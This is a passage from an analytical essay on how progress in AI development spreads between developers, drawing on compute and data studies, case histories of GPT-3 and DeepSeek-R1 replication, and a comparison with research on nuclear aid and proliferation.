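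If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the threefold yearly progress comes from the growing return on the transformer, a 2017 design, as compute budgets rise, rather than from new know-how that somebody could publish or leak each year. They illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. The series' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

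Small developers would then have gained much less than the headline rate. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total saving at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years. But an H100 chip can do 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, so this comparison exaggerates any real company's disadvantage. If the 63% growth corresponds to budgets rising 4.1-fold a year, as they did for notable models, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get roughly a fifth of the leader's saving from the same design change.

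The evidence for this is suggestive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls it conclusive, which is too strong for experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and had to be extrapolated by four or five orders of magnitude. Past models can't settle the matter either, because Ho and colleagues found that versions of their formula in which the effect of scale changes over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Some support comes from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, in which a University of Chicago team surveyed the literature, ran some small tests and concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

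Small models have nevertheless improved enormously. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the minimum compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. This is consistent with the experiments, which covered model design but not data, distillation or later training. Small developers may gain as much from those as large ones do, or more.

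### Shared progress and private advantage

Mertens and colleagues also tried to separate know-how that everyone had from know-how that one company kept. They estimated a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. Progress common to all developers cut compute needs 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those periods. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring know-how that has spread, but it can't show whether developers learned from each other or made the same discoveries independently.

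The differences between companies were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. If another company could steal that whole advantage, it would gain the equivalent of several years of shared progress.

There are reasons to doubt that it could. DeepSeek has a reputation for cheap training, so its low position suggests that the measure captures more than skill. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and high-quality datasets among the possible sources of a company's advantage, and Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic text can do. Results also vary greatly within companies: after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Specialised models explain some of that gap, but it is hard to call an advantage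 a company secret if half of the company's own models don't benefit from it.

At the frontier, compute mattered most. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period. They estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much GPT-4.5 used. Their data also end in March 2025. Ho has since observed that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

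### Better data at the same compute

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han directly compared the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text with fixed compute budgets. The earliest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick text likely to improve a model.

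At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2025 recipe and 2025 text together cut it by about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate savings would give. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall in their tests, where the individual savings multiplied to 21.7-fold but the combination gave 7.9-fold. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap, so a developer that already has good data probably gains less from a better recipe than the separate figures suggest.

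The 12-fold figure may not hold for large models. Poor text harms them less than it harms small models, which have less capacity, and strict filtering leaves too little text for a very large run. The figure also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older Reddit collection, perhaps because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which the best new dataset reportedly gave a tenfold saving but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

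Patel and Han's experiment used only public text. Publishing a well-filtered collection helps every developer with the compute to use it, and doesn't require a finished model first. But the supply is limited because most of these collections are drawn from the same archive of web pages.

Data and methods are also hard to tell apart. A classifier that filters web pages is a method, but the pages it keeps are data. Beren Millidge similarly argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because earlier training had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks and learn from those successes.

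The distinction between data and training tricks matters for rivals because the two may spread differently. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that competitors can extract data from a public API but not training tricks, and that open models trail by only a few months because data drives most of the progress. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't clearly follow, since tricks can also spread through papers and new employees, and good engineers may rediscover them independently.

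### What more money buys

In the breakdown of development costs cited earlier, hardware and research staff made up at least three-quarters of the total. Purchased data has since become a large expense too. Much of that spending goes to training environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a website or a software project, where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, and IEEE Spectrum reports that laboratories are investing billions in environments. Developers still spend much more on compute, but *A Stargate for Data*, an opinion piece by willdepue, argues that they should come to invest as much in data.

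Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so a $1 billion investment would cover about nine days. Even $10 billion, which very few investors could provide, would bring only a small gain in capability. If the developer used it to raise its training compute by 25% for a year, a model that would have scored 50% on MMLU-Pro would score about 52%, according to Mertens and colleagues' equation. In the *Rosetta Stone* fit, the same increase is equivalent to about 25 days of progress at the frontier.

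Even that assumes the developer can find the chips and the electricity to run them. The supply of both is largely fixed over a few months, so a developer with more money may get more compute only by outbidding somebody else, which would make its gain partly a rival's loss. Over several years, high prices can lead to more factories and power stations. The accounting studies record only the compute that went into finished models, so they can't show how much of an extra billion becomes extra compute. Mertens and colleagues do doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate, and they expect frontier progress to slow if it doesn't.

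Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, describe a disagreement over whether private investors could keep paying if costs continue to rise, or whether governments would have to step in. If private money ran out, a training run could depend on a government grant, and there would be little reason to discount the grant's contribution on the grounds that another funder would have replaced it.

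### Suppliers that serve several rivals

Outside companies make much of the expert-written data and many of the training environments. No good statistics exist on the size of this market, but *Feeding the machine*, an article on the trade, gives rough estimates by investors and insiders of more than $10 billion a year, most of it spent by about five buyers. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and sold to all the leading laboratories. Its competitor Surge AI had passed $1 billion by August 2025.

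When several rival developers buy training tasks from the same supplier, money from one can help the others even if no developer shares a model. The first customer pays the supplier to recruit physicists, learn which tasks improve a model, and write software to check the answers, so the next customer gets a better service. How much the next customer benefits depends on the contracts, and sales figures don't show whether a supplier sells the same tasks twice or only reuses its experience.

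Some kinds of data may be hard to replace at any price. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of such data would slow progress but not stop it. The delay could still matter a great deal to a rival, and a company that already held these records for one profession could help its customers avoid it.

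A gift of $10 million would be about 0.7% of the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, a data supplier, but only 0.025% of a year's compute spending at Anthropic's recent rate. The money would do more at the supplier, and several developers might benefit. But suppliers don't always keep serving several developers, and Meta has since absorbed most of Scale AI.

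## How other developers caught up with GPT-3 and with reasoning models

Unlike the accounting studies, case histories can trace how one developer's gain reaches another. The most detailed is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), which reconstructs how other developers came to have models similar to GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 and offered it only through an API.

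Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. As he explains in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he searched a database of published models, asked people in the field about attempts he might have missed, and chose nine models for close study. Seven, including GPT-3, met the definition. The other two seemed to be unsuccessful attempts to build one: PanGu-α, from a group that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI. The project took about 500 hours. Cottier interviewed or emailed roughly 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

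### Who caught up, and when

Cottier looked for four mechanisms of diffusion:

- Open publication, where a developer makes its model, code, data or method public.
- Replication, where someone trains a model from scratch with the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original.
- Incremental research, where someone makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
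- Multiple discovery, where two developers arrive at the same result independently.

He left out leaks and espionage because he found no sign that they had played a part.

| Model | Developer | Date | Outsiders who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020, published a year later | None |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | None |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | None |
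| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | None |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | July 2022 | Anyone |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. The first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first comparable model whose weights outsiders could get. All nine of the GPT-3-like models that Cottier found between GPT-3 and OPT-175B came from incremental research. He suspects that developers preferred this to copying because a larger model, or one in another language, attracts more attention than a replica.

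Even the 23 months may be too short. OPT-175B only just passed Cottier's test, with scores averaging about 2% below GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

### What held developers back

Compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models at this scale. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that trial runs and other experiments brought the total to about $49 million. The estimates quoted earlier were much lower. For a typical project of this kind, he estimates that total compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as the raw text.

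Meta's final run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, roughly a seventh of the cost of training GPT-3 two years earlier. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which had about 2.5 times the peak speed of the older ones and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. That would mean better engineering more than doubled the speed Meta got from each chip, although Cottier is unsure whether the two companies measured it the same way.

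Skill could partly make up for a shortage of money. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3 on a compute budget of $2 million would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs and less efficient training, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough. He was 70% confident that the simple model behind these figures was roughly right.

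A lack of data or methods hardly held anyone back. Developers could collect text from the web cheaply, and the papers on all nine models gave details of the architecture and training settings. Publishing methods still mattered, because methods were easy to get as a result of developers continuing to publish them. Cottier estimates that seeing a model's training settings saves someone copying it about 8% of the total compute.

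Other methods could save much more compute. In March 2022, DeepMind published its correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Cottier calculates that this cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. The correction appeared too late for Meta to use in OPT-175B, so a study of who had caught up by mid-2022 could capture little of its effect.

### The effect of knowing that it works

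Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up other developers the most, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seem not to have known how useful such a large model would be, or how predictably models improved as they got larger. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

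Google was not short of resources, but it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, compared with seven for DeepMind. Cottier attributes the difference to attention to language models, since DeepMind had started expanding its own before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

OpenAI kept the GPT-3 paper dull and didn't publish the usual blog post, to avoid attracting attention. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, after early API users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. OpenAI had kept the weights to itself, but letting people use the finished model still showed rivals what it could do.

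Finished models are hard to rank against know-how because releasing a model also spreads a kind of know-how. Rivals learn, without spending anything, that the method works, which is most useful to those who already have everything else they need. There is little evidence of how large this effect is, though. Cottier couldn't tell whether the two laboratories were responding to inside information, the paper or the later excitement, and he says he is very uncertain whether the excitement influenced their decisions.

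### Donated computing power

EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. It began with free access to Google's AI chips, through a program Google used to test and promote them, but this was not enough for a model of that size. CoreWeave, a cloud company that was just starting out, then supplied Nvidia chips for free because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what training a large model required.

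EleutherAI paid nothing for compute and released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The model had 20 billion weights, used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed clearly worse. Sid Black, its main contributor, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skills to replicate GPT-3 in full, and blamed a shortage of chips for its failure to do so. Cottier thought this estimate was probably overconfident, but he saw a more than 20% chance that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute.

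BLOOM had better funding. Two French research agencies, CNRS and GENCI, provided €3 million for computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The AI company Hugging Face largely led the collaboration, which included more than a thousand researchers. Anyone could download the finished model, which had 176 billion weights.

The French grant of computing time was an early input, but most of its effect still reached other developers, because BigScience already had people who could use it and they published what they made. The grant may have made less difference than it seems, since BigScience might have found another sponsor. Approved researchers had also been able to get OPT-175B from Meta two months before BigScience released its model, so the main beneficiaries were people who could not get Meta's approval.

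EleutherAI also received sponsored compute, but not enough to train the model it wanted. Neither sponsor helped anyone reach the frontier. Cottier judged that sponsored compute in the West had so far helped academic groups, independent groups and smaller companies catch up with where the leaders were in 2020. He thought it was less likely to affect who leads, but noted that it could help a small developer grow into a serious competitor. Sponsoring compute also lets a government support AI development without hiring its own specialists.

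### Why downloads soon outnumbered builders

Until May 2022, an organisation that wanted the weights of a GPT-3-like model had to train its own or work with someone who could. Training one cost millions of dollars, and only about a dozen such models are known from that period. Once someone had posted weights, others could copy them for little more than the cost of storage.

In *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, Cottier estimates that about 1,000 researchers (range 200 to 3,000) were eligible for access to OPT-175B. By comparison, he counted 73 people in the core teams of the models for which he had figures. BLOOM was even easier to get, because anyone with a decent internet connection and 329 gigabytes of storage could download it without approval.

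Running BLOOM took eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $240 a day to rent. In a day they could generate about 150 million words, for which OpenAI's API would have charged about $4,000. Cottier guessed that 5,000 people had the skill to set this up, with a range of 100 to 45,000, and later said he might have overestimated the difficulty. A researcher who studies toxic language told IEEE Spectrum that he would love to use OPT-175B but that few research laboratories had the infrastructure to run it. Most people could avoid setting up BLOOM themselves by using it through a website that Hugging Face provided.

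Having the weights spared someone with a specific use in mind the largest expense. Cottier estimates that generating as much text as 1% of the posts on Twitter for a year would have cost $160,000 in computing, plus about $250,000 in labour. Developing a GPT-3 replica would have taken around $13 million of compute. A company serving millions of customers would save a smaller share of its costs by having the weights. In February 2023, Cottier corrected his earlier claim that running a model costs less than developing it. He now thought the most successful commercial models took much more compute in total to run than to develop.

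The leading developers gained very little from the posted weights. DeepMind and Google already had better models by then, and Cottier doubts that an existing model's weights would have helped them much in developing their next one.

### How small releases add up

Cottier's strongest challenge to the idea that help weakens with distance is what he calls a diffusion cascade. In such a cascade, a developer keeps its model closed, but other people publish tools, data, smaller models and details of their methods, which together make an equivalent much easier to build. He scored how important each of these was in the GPT-3 cases, from 1 to 5.

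| What people released | Example | Known users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tools | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, BigScience | 5 |
| Methods in papers | GPT-3's training settings | EleutherAI | 4 |
| Smaller models | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Nvidia, as the basis for an 8-billion-weight model | 3 |
| Datasets | EleutherAI's The Pile | EleutherAI, Meta | 3 |

Nvidia built a language model based on the design of GPT-2 and in 2019 published the code, called Megatron-LM. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but in 2021 researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere published a paper explaining how to spread a training run across thousands of chips, and released their code. Four other developers then used Megatron-LM for their own large models. Nvidia had a commercial reason to help, because these developers would train their models on its chips.

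Meta, a far richer developer, also used EleutherAI's data, training OPT-175B on part of The Pile. EleutherAI's volunteers had built the dataset without funding and released it for free.

Each release had a modest effect. Cottier estimates that using GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI about a month. He thinks a lack of suitable public code delayed it by two months, and a lack of data and processing tools by another four weeks. Together these effects come to around four months in a project that took more than a year. He estimates that the lack of code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only two weeks.

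These inputs are complements, so each release makes the others more useful, and the effect of any single one is very hard to estimate in advance. A donor who assessed each release separately might therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

However, free tools and data could not replace compute. EleutherAI fell short of GPT-3 even though it had Megatron-LM, The Pile and GPT-3's settings. The cascade reduced the skill and time needed to build a large model, but someone still had to pay for the training run. Until BLOOM, the cascade mainly helped organisations that could train models and did little directly for ordinary users.

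### How much weight the GPT-3 cases can bear

GPT-3 may have been unusually hard to copy. A reader pointed out that small developers had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 much sooner. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival models, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. He calculated that, with newer chips as well, it might have cost 36 times less to train. This fits his view that compute was the main obstacle, but it means the 23-month delay is a poor guide to how long other AI systems take to spread.

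His rankings are also largely personal judgements. Many of his estimates span a factor of ten, and his confidence intervals often reflect his own sense of the odds rather than a statistical calculation. He reports medium to high confidence in his account of the cases and low to medium confidence in his predictions. He guessed that if the cases did not generalise at all, the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would change by about 20 percentage points on average.

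Public records also omit models that developers keep secret. One commenter on the study guessed that Anthropic, which employed people who had built GPT-3, had matched that model internally by mid-2021. If so, know-how spread through people changing employers, which none of Cottier's four mechanisms clearly covers.

Publication habits have also changed. Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers would publish less on average, and OpenAI did not disclose how it made GPT-4, which fits that forecast. He found that methods were not an obstacle, but that finding applies to a period when developers still described them. If a developer now keeps a method secret, its leak or publication could help other developers far more than his ranking implies.

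### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models, the later case, write a long reasoning trace before they answer, in which they may check their work or try another approach. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, without publishing its training method or showing users the full traces. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 with a paper and downloadable weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's performance as comparable to o1's and its training costs as relatively low.

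The four months between o1 and R1 look like a faster version of what happened with GPT-3 and Gopher, with OpenAI showing that an approach worked and a capable rival then working out how to do it. Alibaba's Qwen team also released a reasoning model, QwQ, before the end of 2024. But neither R1 nor QwQ shows how much o1 helped the developers that followed. DeepSeek researchers had described R1's main training algorithm in early 2024, before o1 came out, so they may already have been heading in the same direction. DeepSeek has also been accused of training on the outputs of American models. If it did, finished models helped produce R1 as well.

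The effects of R1's own release are easier to separate, because DeepSeek published some parts and withheld others. The paper described the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Under GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, simple rules score them, and training makes the better answers more likely. For a maths problem, the rule may compare the final answer with the correct one. DeepSeek did not release its training data, the full settings, or the 800,000 examples it had used to train smaller models to reason.

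R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, learned by reinforcement learning without first imitating example reasoning traces. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, and SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried to reproduce this in small models, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). This kind of training needs neither R1's weights nor its outputs, so DeepSeek's paper could help these groups even if they never downloaded the model.

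The developers still needed a starting model that could solve some problems. They could download one that someone else had already paid to train, and that training was the largest part of the compute cost.

Other groups used R1 itself to produce training data. Zhang and colleagues describe eight public datasets, ranging from 817 to 1.4 million examples, that draw on R1's reasoning traces. A group called Light-R1 trained a student model on one of them, and it scored 73.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own student model of the same size. DeepSeek had withheld its examples, but other groups could generate new ones with R1. Unlike in the GPT-3 cases, a finished model was therefore also a source of data. DeepSeek may not have needed to post the weights for this to happen, since its API also showed customers the reasoning traces.

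Light-R1 was built using models from several other developers. The team gathered a million maths problems and used a small model from another project, DeepScaleR, to find the harder ones. R1 then wrote solutions, and one of DeepSeek's smaller models helped to select about 3,000 especially difficult examples for a second round of training. The model being trained started as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. All of these were finished models that anyone could download and use, and the Light-R1 team used them as parts or tools for making a new one.

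These reproductions were quick partly because they attempted less than Meta had with OPT-175B. The student models that Zhang and colleagues compare were much smaller than R1, and most of the datasets concentrated on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Some scores may also be too high, because only two projects explicitly reported properly removing test questions from their training data, and Light-R1's researchers found questions from a popular maths test in several public datasets. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed more broadly to reproduce every stage of R1's training in the open. It released 220,000 maths problems with R1's solutions, but repeating the full process also required replacing the data and settings that DeepSeek had kept private.

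## A comparison: which kinds of nuclear aid spread weapons

The histories of GPT-3 and R1 involve too few developers to compare kinds of help statistically. Nuclear aid has a longer record. Since the 1950s, governments have given one another aid ranging from training for physicists to whole plants for making weapons material, and political scientists have studied which recipients went on to get nuclear weapons. If help does less the further it is from a finished product, the training should have mattered much less than the plants.

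Most of this research, like the accounting studies, measures how help affected the recipient. It is relevant to third parties only where a recipient passed the technology on, as Pakistan did.

### Designs, material and plants

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, distinguished "sensitive" nuclear aid from all other kinds. A state received sensitive aid if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that could make such material. Specialists regard getting this material as the hardest step towards a bomb. The definition excludes scientific exchanges, help with uranium mining, help with research or power reactors, and help with the aircraft or missiles that might carry a weapon. Kroenig required two sources for each case and found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000.

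His data have one entry per country per year, 5,901 in all, covering 156 countries. He analysed them with a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each characteristic of a state multiplies its risk of acquiring weapons in a given year:

risk = baseline risk × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of a state, such as its wealth or a long rivalry with another state, and each b is the number that best fits the data. For sensitive aid, x is 1 if the state has ever received any and 0 otherwise.

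Sensitive aid multiplied the risk by about 28 when the model included no other factors. After Kroenig controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, the coefficient (b) was 2.09, so recipients had about eight times the risk of similar states without such aid (e^2.09 ≈ 8.1). His standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 times. A state's own industry was an even stronger predictor, as states that made steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity had about 31 times the risk of states below that level.

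These results depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive aid. The effect was still statistically significant when Kroenig dropped any one of the three, but not when he dropped any two. The other nine recipients of sensitive aid had no nuclear weapons by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006. Japan, which got help from France in 1971, never pursued nuclear weapons in the period.

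In individual cases, suppliers passed on a lot of skill along with the equipment. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built the main facilities at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers watch its nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a weapon. When China supplied a plant to Pakistan in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until it was fully working.

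Iraq is the closest example of what money can do without such help. It received some Italian aid in the 1970s, but from 1981 to 1991 it spent billions of dollars on several methods of making weapons material, most of which failed. Kroenig treats the programme as a failure. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the programme ended after the 1990–91 Gulf War, which would mean that money had bought progress, though slowly.

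### Reactors, training and civil agreements

Kroenig also tested whether ever having received foreign help to build a research or power reactor was related to acquiring nuclear weapons. States that had received such help were less likely to acquire weapons in every version of his model, and the difference was statistically significant in some. He suggests the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be the reason, since it offers states civil technology in return for giving up the bomb.

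Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Fuhrmann found that states receiving peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of training scientists and supplying reactors, and he concluded that no kind of nuclear aid is proliferation-proof.

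India is one of his two case studies. In 1955 Canada agreed to build India a research reactor, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) nevertheless calls Canada "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". Kroenig does not list India as a recipient of sensitive aid because his definition excludes research reactors. So at least one of the six countries he counts as getting the bomb without sensitive aid had substantial help of another kind.

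The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up partly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, inspects civil nuclear facilities but also runs technical cooperation programmes. According to Miller's summary, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that states receiving IAEA technical aid on nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig make the stronger, causal claim that the programmes increase the probability of proliferation.

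In his own study, Miller examined the narrower question of whether countries with a power reactor running or under construction are more likely to seek weapons. Before he adjusted for other differences, such countries had a 0.51% annual probability of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for the rest. But they also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After he accounted for that, their odds were only about 1.4 times as high, a difference that chance could easily produce. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of a nuclear energy programme was negative.

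| Help or activity | Study | Link with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon designs, weapons material or plants to make it | Kroenig | About 8 times the risk of acquiring weapons |
| Foreign help to build a research or power reactor | Kroenig | Lower risk, significant only in some models |
| Civil agreements, including training | Fuhrmann | More likely to start a programme and to succeed |
| IAEA technical aid on nuclear fuel | Brown and Kaplow | More likely to pursue or acquire weapons |
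| Power reactor running or under construction | Miller | No clear link |

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors like the one Canada built for India. He found no clear link, but he acknowledges that so few states have ever sought weapons that his analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

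### Which states ask for aid, and which get it

A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek help building one, so some of the apparent effect of aid may come from wanting weapons. Kroenig partly addressed this by repeating his analysis on the 18 states that had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive aid multiplied the risk by about 4.4 (95% interval about 1.1 to 17) instead of 8.1. The lower figure is more relevant to what aid adds, though states with programmes could still differ in how much they wanted them to succeed.

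He also compared recipients with the most similar non-recipients and found an even larger effect, of about 13 times. But he matched states on traits such as wealth, industry and rivalries, not on whether they already had a weapons programme, so this check does little to resolve the worry about motive.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a companion study, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig found that strategic considerations explained sensitive aid better than economic ones, and that states were more likely to help those with whom they shared an enemy. The Soviet Union aided China from 1958 to 1960 partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. A dangerous enemy could thus give a state both a reason to want the bomb and a supplier willing to help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) also found strategic motives behind civil agreements.

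The order of events raises the same problem for civil aid. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started building power reactors after their weapons efforts had begun, so the reactors cannot have caused the decision to seek weapons. Pakistan's first power reactor started running 11 months after its weapons programme began. In Miller's data, Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before it sought weapons, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted them.

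Fuhrmann's finding about security threats fits two explanations. Having the technical ability may lead a threatened government to build a bomb it would not otherwise have considered. Or the government may have wanted the bomb from the start and signed civil agreements to get closer to it. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and Miller still treats the direction of cause as an open problem in his later work. Miller measures weapons programmes a year after reactors to reduce this problem, but a government can plan more than a year ahead.

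Selection can also make civil aid look safer than it is, when states that want weapons avoid it. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a state that wants to work in secret may do without civil nuclear power. Iraq did this after Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981. Two years later, the CIA reported no identifiable Iraqi weapons programme and thought that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor.

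### How Pakistan passed its technology on

The Soviet Union's aid to China indirectly helped other countries. China tested its first weapon in 1964, and between 1981 and 1986 it gave Pakistan weapons material, technology for making more, and a weapon design. From 1987 to 2002, Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network associated with the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. These three states are third parties in the sense used for AI, because they gained from help that China had given to Pakistan.

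Pakistan probably assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1990, about three years after it began supplying nuclear technology to others. A recipient of aid can therefore start spreading technology before it has a finished product of its own, and a donor who looks only at finished products would miss this.

Kroenig considers the network's transfers state-sponsored, citing evidence that Pakistani heads of state and army chiefs supported them. On his account, the network did not escape the government's control in the way that leaked weights escape a developer's. The government could presumably have stopped at least some of the transfers. Egyptian officials may also have met members of the network, but Egypt received nothing from Pakistan.

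Of the three customers, Libya received the widest range of help, including a weapon design, but later agreed to give up its programme. North Korea got the bomb, but it is uncertain how much Pakistan's help contributed. IAEA analysis concluded in 1992 that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and Kroenig dates the first Pakistani aid to 1997. Iran made progress with Pakistani technology, but Miller still listed it among the states without weapons in 2017.

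Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that states which import nuclear technology still struggle if they lack the practical knowledge that comes from running a weapons programme. Libya fits his argument, although its programme ended partly because of a political decision. The cases of Israel and Pakistan suggest that a supplier can provide much of that knowledge by sending its own people or training the recipient's.

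### Where AI differs

Kroenig's data include no transfers of a finished bomb, so his results only compare different inputs. The inputs that mattered most were those that got a state past the hardest step. This supports attenuation only in a modified form, in which the effect of help depends on whether it removes the recipient's main obstacle. For most developers trying to match GPT-3, that obstacle was compute. A large grant of computing time to people who already know how to train models may therefore be more like a plant for producing weapons material than a physics course, even though it comes well before a finished model.

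He combined designs, material and plants in a single yes-or-no variable, so his results don't show which helped most. This omission is important for AI. A plant keeps producing material, much as a training method can improve one model after another, while a delivery of material is used up. Model weights differ from both because they aren't used up, but they don't produce a better model by themselves.

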